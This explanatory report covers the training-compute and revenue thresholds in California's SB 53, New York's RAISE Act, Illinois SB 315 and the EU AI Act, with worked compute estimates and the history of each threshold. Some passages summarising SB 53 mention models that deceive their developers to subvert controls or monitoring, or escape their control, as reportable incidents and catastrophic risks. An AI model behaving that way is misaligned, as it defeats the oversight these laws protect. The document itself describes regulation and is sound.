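# Training-compute and revenue thresholds in frontier AI law, and how their duties reach smaller firms by contract

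## What the thresholds are and which laws use them

Frontier AI laws place safety and disclosure duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act has rules for the same class of models. The state laws target rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with nobody supervising it. Only a few companies can build models that might do such things. To separate them from the many others that make or sell AI, lawmakers used the amount of computation that went into training a model. The three states also use the developer's annual revenue. A company that trains no model above the computation threshold has no duties under these state laws. But if it buys from, sells to or raises money from companies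 that do train such models, they can impose similar demands on it by contract.

### The two numbers

A legal threshold is a figure at which a duty begins. A law could instead use a standard in words, such as "a model capable of causing a catastrophe", which an agency or a court would have to apply to each model. A figure is quicker to apply, and a company can work out in advance whether the duty applies to it. But a figure does not measure danger directly, so it can cover models that pose little danger and miss dangerous ones.

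A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps that a developer's machines perform while training a model. Lawmakers write it as a power of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second without pause would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take a little under four months. Engineers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, which measures speed.

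The laws apply their compute thresholds only to foundation models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system that only forecasts the weather would fail at least the second condition, however much compute its training used. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

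The duties fall on developers. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and the definition counts computing power the developer intends to use as well as what it has already used. A company can therefore become a frontier developer months before it has a finished model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory inside a big corporate group has to count the group's revenue toward the $500 million.

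The 10^26 threshold predates all of the state laws. The Biden administration first used it in the 2023 executive order on AI, when no model on the market had crossed it, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article by Michelle Lopes Maldonado for the Center for Data Innovation. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. Crossing it creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, the AI Act's term for its most heavily regulated category of general-purpose model. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. The American definitions allow no such rebuttal and treat any foundation model above 10^26 as a frontier model, however it performs.

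| Regime | Training compute | Revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption that the developer can rebut | None | In force |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million, for the upper tier | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million, for the upper tier | From 1 January 2027 |
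| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million, for the upper tier | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The revenue test applies in addition to the compute test, though the history of the New York law makes this easy to miss. Morrison Foerster's client alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act* correctly reports that the March 2026 amendment replaced a compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with a revenue-based one, but the change affected only the upper tier. A company still has to train a model above 10^26 operations before the Act applies to it at all, and its revenue then determines which duties it has. All three state laws would cover a start-up with no revenue that trains a model above that threshold, with the lighter set of duties, but not a supermarket chain with $40 billion in sales and no frontier model.

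The training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is no longer hypothetical, as it was in 2023. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model to pass it was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed SB 53.

### What California requires of each tier

SB 53 is the model for the other two state laws and the only one of the three already in force. It was signed on 29 September 2025, according to *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law centres on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Property damage does not include a fall in share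 prices. The risk counts only if the model would contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Most of this would normally appear on a product page. A developer that already publishes a system card or model card (the technical document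 that usually accompanies a release) can comply by including the information there.

Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same is true of loss of control over a model. But a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. This applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

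Frontier developers in both tiers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. They may not retaliate against employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

A large frontier developer owes all of this and a good deal more. It must write and publish a frontier AI framework, meaning a document that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten subjects, among them:

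- the capability levels at which the developer considers a model dangerous, and how it tests for them
- the use of outside evaluators
- the security of unreleased model weights
- the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Its transparency reports must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and outside evaluators' role in them.

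The last upper-tier disclosure is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models. The developer sends it to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, and the summary is exempt from the state's public records law. Companies often use a new model internally for some time before selling it, and a transparency report, due only at release, would miss that period. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for employees' safety concerns and send monthly updates to the person who raised one.

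SB 53 contains no safety standard that a model must meet. A developer explains whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, and readers are largely left to judge whether the explanation is adequate. The framework has some force because the developer must comply with whatever it has written. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, so in practice it makes voluntary promises enforceable. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Developers have an incentive to promise less so that they have less to breach, and publication is the main check on this.

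The penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of an upper-tier company's revenue. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied fines to the cost of the computing power. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts them at up to 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. On a training run costing $200 million, the first fine could have reached $20 million.

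### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the Act initially included a floor of $100 million in computing costs and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. The March 2026 amendment removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Morrison Foerster reports that it also cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The firm reads the frameworks and transparency reports that the Act now requires as identical to California's.

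The remaining differences are mostly in reporting deadlines and supervision. A frontier developer in New York has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. That office has broad power to make rules and may add reporting requirements, so the New York duties could grow without a new statute.

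New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the office every two years and pay a share of its running costs. The statement must name the company's owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more. A company that operates a frontier model in New York without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day as well as the payments it owes. California requires no such filing. New York's Act lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections and, unlike SB 53, exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may reach developers outside California.

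Illinois went further than either. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify the Act's main innovation as a yearly audit by an independent third party. California's legislators had considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower rules and the disclosure filing begin on 1 January 2027, while large developers have until 1 January 2028 to meet the framework and audit requirements.

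The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, requires the auditor to have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, although it can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes away. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and disclosure rules, describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Because the audit tests compliance,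 a developer could presumably pass by following a framework that requires little of it.

In other respects the Senate text combines its two predecessors. It has New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a similar disclosure filing that developers renew every year, and whistleblower protections like California's. Fines again run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The clause that creates these fines names only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer in Illinois must publish transparency reports and report incidents but faces no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

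Lawyers disagree about how much these differences matter. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine sees three substantially harmonized laws that amount to a de facto national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate them in all three states. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) goes further and calls the three laws an apparently coordinated set. The case for harmony is stronger on the question of who is covered, because the compute and revenue thresholds are the same in all three states, and a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would adopt them federally. The laws differ in their deadlines, filings and audit requirements, so a developer can determine once whether it is covered but will then have three sets of paperwork to complete.

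### Which companies the laws cover

No official list of covered companies exists yet. California doesn't require developers to register, so each one determines its status from its own training records and accounts. New York and Illinois will each publish the names of the large developers that file disclosure statements, and those filings start in January 2027. California also still has to decide which companies should be subject to SB 53 as it puts the law into practice, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with a Carnegie Endowment group under Scott Singer.

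For now, the names of frontier developers come from commentators. When Illinois enacted its law, JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, describing an earlier draft of SB 53 with the same two thresholds, counted only three models above both and named OpenAI and xAI among their makers. Neither source gives each company's compute and revenue figures. Companies as big as Google or Meta clearly exceed the revenue threshold, so whether they are covered depends only on the training compute of their models.

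The count of three models is likely to rise quickly. The research group Epoch AI, whose projections the Center for Data Innovation cites, expects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of covered companies should grow more slowly, because one developer often trains several models above the threshold but counts only once as a frontier developer.

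## How training compute is counted and why it was chosen

To tell whether one of these laws applies, a developer has to estimate how much compute its training run uses. Engineers base the estimate on either the model's design or the hardware that trains it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain both methods in an annex and let developers use either one, or another method. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The definitions in the California and New York laws do not give a method.

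### Estimating from the model and from the hardware

The first method needs two facts: how many parameters, or weights, the model has and how many tokens it processes in training. Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which developers cut text. For an ordinary language model, the estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model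 on about 42 trillion tokens.

Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can take more compute to train than a larger one. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another model, more than six times as large, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP on 3.3 trillion tokens. Data counts each time it is repeated, so when the developer of a third model went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, the Commission counted about 10 trillion tokens.

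For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters, because the rest are not used in the computation for that token. A sparse model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. If the model had 500 billion parameters in total, using that figure by mistake would make the estimate ten times too high and put it well over the EU threshold.

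The second method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can theoretically perform. Utilisation is the share of that speed the developer actually achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieves 40 per cent utilisation. Together the chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second. They pass the EU threshold in under six days and reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

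Both methods leave room for error, and utilisation is the least certain input. At 30 per cent utilisation instead of 40, the same cluster would need 77 days to reach 10^26. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer honestly believes to be accurate within 30 per cent, provided the developer documents its assumptions. An error of that size makes no difference to most companies, because their training compute is thousands of times below any threshold, but it matters for the sparse model above. If the estimate is 9 × 10^24 with a 30 per cent margin, the true figure could be almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

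### What goes into the count

The examples so far cover only the main training run, called pre-training, but the legal count also includes the later stages. After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good attempts.

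The definition in SB 53, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, counts "computing for the original training run" plus computing for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as lifted almost verbatim from California. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model, although neither stage would cross the threshold alone.

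The EU count is also cumulative, and the Commission explains it in much more detail. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material generated by another model), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it builds a model by merging the weights of existing models, it must also count the compute that went into those models.

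The Commission lets developers leave out:

- tests that only measure the model, such as safety evaluations
- exploratory research and failed experiments, even if the staff learned something useful from them
- the training of separate models that score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a larger model whose outputs the developer uses for distillation

American developers have no such list. The California and New York definitions don't mention synthetic data or abandoned experiments, so a developer close to 10^26 operations has to decide for itself whether generating training data counts as training.

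### Whether fine-tuning makes a firm a frontier developer

Cumulative counting raises a difficult question for small firms, because many of them start from a model that somebody else trained. A company with twenty employees might download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and the developer trained it on 33 trillion tokens, using about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of legal documents, the same formula gives 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about three-millionths of the original compute.

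The fine-tuned model is very probably a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the threshold as cumulative, and so does Curl (2025), with some hesitation, in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, Curl argues, it might technically qualify as a frontier developer, even though its business has nothing to do with advancing AI.

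But "frontier model" and "frontier developer" have separate definitions, and Curl does not discuss an important clause in the second. That clause limits the term to a person who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires, so the developer itself must meet the threshold. The twenty-person company used 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/160,000 of the threshold.

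This reading also gives the clause a purpose. By definition, every frontier model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If operations performed by others counted toward a company's total, anyone who had trained a frontier model would meet the condition automatically. SB 53 also supports this reading by instructing the Department of Technology to keep the term, in future revisions, to developers "who are themselves at the frontier".

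The opposite reading is weaker, but a lawyer could argue for it. The clause measures a developer's computing power against the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and those specifications could be read to include the rule about counting the original run. The words "intends to use" would still serve a purpose under this reading, because they would cover a developer that has started a large run but not finished it. A small fine-tuner is probably not a frontier developer in either state, but neither law expressly settles the point, and a cautious customer or investor may still ask about it.

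If the cumulative reading prevailed, the twenty-person company would have only the lighter duties, such as publishing a transparency report for its fine-tuned model. In New York it would face no fine under the Act's main penalty clause, which names only large frontier developers. Airbnb would be in the upper tier if its revenue exceeded $500 million. Either company might also struggle to find out whether it was covered. Curl points out that Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists what a transparency report must contain, and the list does not include training compute.

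Counting only a company's own compute has drawbacks too. Curl worries that application companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could fine-tune open-weight models and offer capabilities at or near the frontier with little oversight. Also, if one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. As a compromise, Curl proposes keeping the cumulative count for models but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business.

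California legislators had considered a more direct solution, which SB 53 does not include. Under SB 1047, a new state body would have set a separate compute threshold for models made by fine-tuning a covered model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A fine-tuner could then have compared its own compute use with a single published figure.

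The EU has a separate compute threshold for companies that modify other people's models, set as a fraction instead of a fixed amount. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a company may become the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute; otherwise, the answer depends on the facts. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses modify existing models and that those making small changes should not be unduly burdened.

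One-third of 2 × 10^26 FLOP is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The twenty-person company's fine-tuning uses roughly 100,000 times less compute than that, so the result is much clearer in Europe than in California. The fraction works less well for big modifications. A company could add 6 × 10^25 FLOP to the same model without triggering the presumption, even though training a new model with a fifth of that amount would put it over the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could still find a significant change on the facts, but it would have to make the case without the presumption.

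### Why lawmakers chose compute

Training compute is one of several things lawmakers could have measured. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked for advice from a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), distinguished four kinds of threshold by whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model (as training compute does), the model itself or its effects.

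| What the threshold measures | Example | When the developer can know it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees, or revenue | Before training | Can miss small but influential laboratories |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Limited as a predictor of risk |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After training | Which tests deserve trust is unsettled |
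| Effects | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not have the data |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the law's purpose. A test of the relevant capability best suits a law meant to prevent a particular misuse, while the number of users best suits one meant to address widespread disruption. They add three practical considerations: how early a developer can know the figure, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two and has some promise on the third.

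Some duties, such as taking care in choosing training data, only make sense if a developer knows before training that the law covers it. Developers have to plan large runs and reserve chips in advance, so they can estimate the compute before they start. EU law relies on this, and the European Commission expects developers to make an estimate before the main run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose first estimate falls below the threshold should keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life.

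Training compute is easy to measure because developers already track it for their own budgets. Evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities takes specialist staff, and two competent teams may disagree about the result, whereas their compute estimates are unlikely to differ by a factor of ten. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, made a similar point in its response to the Working Group's draft. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) argued that differences between developers are usually so large that each will know which side of the threshold it is on.

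Compute is also easier for outsiders to observe than data or algorithms, because a large run needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the usual case for regulating compute, which is that authorities can detect it, restrict access to it through controls on advanced chips, and express it as a number.

Training compute is connected to danger through capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it performs. Weil and colleagues call the correlation with advanced capabilities strong. They think it still holds even though developers have recently begun spending more compute when a model answers a question, because a model with more training compute still tends to do better for any given amount of answering compute. They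 concede that capability is only a stand-in for risk. A more capable model is more likely to be able to help design a weapon, but whether it does depends on its safeguards and on who can use it.

Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts most small companies without a separate test for company size. The 58-day run described earlier takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Compute is only a rough guide to cost, because prices fall and some developers own their chips.

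Even so, Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone. They note that models for text, images and video use very different amounts of it, that better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given result, and that it does not measure how widely people use a model. They also expect distillation and synthetic data to complicate the accounting. They conclude that if legislators use compute thresholds at all, the thresholds may work best as an initial filter, an easy way to find developers that might deserve closer scrutiny. Weil and colleagues also favour compute as a first filter and suggest complementing it with capability evaluations.

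The EU's system is closer to this advice than the American laws are. The developer of a model above 10^25 can use evidence such as test scores to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on criteria that include its capabilities and number of business users. In California and New York, no official reviews a model above 10^26 before the duties apply. The later revenue test sorts companies by their resources, although the Working Group had cautioned against ordinary measures of company size.

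The Working Group influenced how California may change its definitions. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider how early a developer can determine its status, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The Working Group's report gave the same three practical considerations, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed them in its analysis of the bill in July 2025, a month after the report came out.

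### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The case for measuring compute is much stronger than the case for either threshold number. The American threshold comes from the 2023 executive order, which required developers to report safety-test results for certain models. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, quotes the order as covering models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". California's definition repeats that phrase word for word.

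None of the sixteen legislative findings that open SB 53 explains the 10^26 figure. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the people who recommended it, but his recommendation doesn't supply a technical reason. No model had reached 10^26 in 2023, so the number may have been a round figure a little above the compute used to train the largest models of the day. If so, it was a reasonable guess about where new capabilities might appear, but it didn't measure where they become dangerous.

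The AI Act sets the EU's threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission takes that number as given. Its guidelines cite a passage in the Act's preamble that calls cumulative compute a relevant metric for identifying high-impact capabilities. That passage supports using compute as the measure, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is 10^25 rather than, for example, 3 × 10^25.

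The AI Act's basic duties cover all general-purpose models, and the European Commission has documented how it derived the lower compute threshold it uses to identify them quickly. The Act's preamble suggests that a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should qualify, so the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of about that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission chose 10^23 as typical. A model trained with more compute than that is presumed to be general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

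Even this threshold rose tenfold during drafting. The consultation paper had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission explains that its earlier sample included several models that academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research. It decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover, and removing them raised the threshold. The calculation estimates only how much compute a typical billion-parameter model takes. Deciding how much compute makes a model dangerous is harder, and the Commission has published no comparable calculation for 10^25.

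The gap between the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and SB 53's threshold of 10^26 is hard to explain as a disagreement about danger. The 400-billion-parameter model from the first example, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would create no duties under SB 53. Part of the gap makes sense as legal design, because the EU threshold can be lower if developers of harmless models can rebut the presumption. But Ansari doubts that 10^25 separates high-risk models from the rest, and reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26, which would match SB 53.

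Researchers disagree about whether the law should use compute thresholds at all, so the specific values now in law cannot reflect a scientific consensus. Bommasani describes three camps in the literature. Heim and Koessler, among others, consider compute thresholds desirable if they are well designed. Hooker argues that they are poor proxies for risk and that lawmakers should avoid them. A third group, which includes Bommasani, would accept them only in combination with measures more closely tied to risk.

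### Who checks the figure

In practice, a developer counts its own operations and uses the result to decide whether the law applies to it. Ansari found that the AI Act and the revoked executive order both relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that neither regime had an independent technical way to check them. The EU does require a developer's notification to give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at it. But a company that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold will not notify the Commission, which would then have to discover the model some other way.

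The American states have even less information for checking a developer's count. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish or file its compute total. The annual audits in Illinois will apply only to large frontier developers, so they won't routinely reach a company that has decided it isn't one. Citing New York's experience with an earlier AI policy, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule can fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them. When a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt.

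Cloud companies' billing records could allow better checks, because they already include the type of chip each customer uses and for how many hours. With those records, an inspector could apply the hardware formula and would need to estimate only the utilisation. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. However, one provider's records do not cover what a customer runs in its own data centre or rents from a competitor.

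The 2023 executive order had begun to use infrastructure in this way. Besides setting a threshold for models, it required reports from companies hosting clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with very fast internal networking. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster with exactly that capacity would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The requirement ended with the order.

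Software can also help distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against a customer trying to disguise a training run. A tamper-resistant counter inside each chip would be harder to evade, but Ansari found no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips contained it.

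## Why a revenue test was added to the compute test

Lawmakers at first expected a high compute threshold to exempt small companies by itself and, as Caputo (2025) explains, to keep the burden on the large companies best able to bear it. That expectation weakened as compute got cheaper and investors began giving very small teams enough money to train very large models. California and New York therefore each added a second test, which was first based on the cost of training the model and later on the developer's revenue.

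### From training cost to revenue

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost condition late. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, they did so because critics expected the compute threshold to cover far more than frontier models as prices fell. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million and meets both conditions. At half that price, the same run would cost about $69 million and the model would fall outside the bill.

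Newsom's veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, criticised SB 1047 for focusing only on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or worse. That is an argument for covering more developers, but over the summer of 2025 the legislature mostly moved toward covering fewer.

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 covered any developer that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations and had no cost or revenue test. The drafters evidently thought they didn't need one, because they wrote in a draft finding that the threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". Eight days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out amendments that added a test of $100 million in annual gross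 revenue. The amendments also seem to delete that finding, since they reletter the ones after it.

The committee's two reasons for adding a revenue test don't fit together well. It cited the Working Group's view that compute alone is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate, and it wanted to spare smaller start-ups an undue burden. A revenue test eases that burden, but it doesn't make the law better at finding dangerous models, because a company's sales are an even weaker guide than its compute to what its model can do.

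The committee took the $100 million figure from a transparency framework that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had proposed on 7 July. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave two examples of a possible cutoff: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. California adopted only the revenue example. The spending cutoff could have covered a laboratory that spends heavily on research and has little to sell, whereas the July amendments left such a laboratory with no duties.

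Amendments dated 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, so fewer companies would have the full set of duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and does not base the number on any estimate of compliance costs. The same amendments created the lower tier, which restored some duties for the low-revenue developers that the July amendments had exempted, so that every developer above 10^26 operations would have at least a few.

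New York adopted the same test through negotiation. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of $100 million in compute costs. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its whole text with California's law. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a text that took much of its wording from California's law but kept several New York provisions, such as the 72-hour reporting deadline. The revenue test came with the Californian wording, so New York's switch isn't independent evidence that a revenue test works better than a compute-cost test.

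| Version | Compute | Second test | A developer that meets only the compute test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | No duties |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | 10^26 | None | All duties |
| SB 53, amendments of 16 July 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $100 million | No duties |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Lighter duties |
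| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | No duties |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Lighter duties |

### The fixed cost of compliance

Training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be, and revenue is a rough guide to whether its developer can afford to comply.

The case for adding a revenue test depends on compliance costs being largely fixed. A frontier AI framework has to cover the same ten subjects whether the developer has 50 employees or 50,000. Suppose that writing and updating the framework and preparing the quarterly summaries costs $2 million a year (an invented figure). That is 20 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales, 0.4 per cent for one with $500 million, and 0.002 per cent for one with $100 billion. The expense could stop the smallest company from hiring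 engineers. Some costs vary, since a developer that releases more models writes more transparency reports, but a small developer can't shrink its framework in proportion to its sales.

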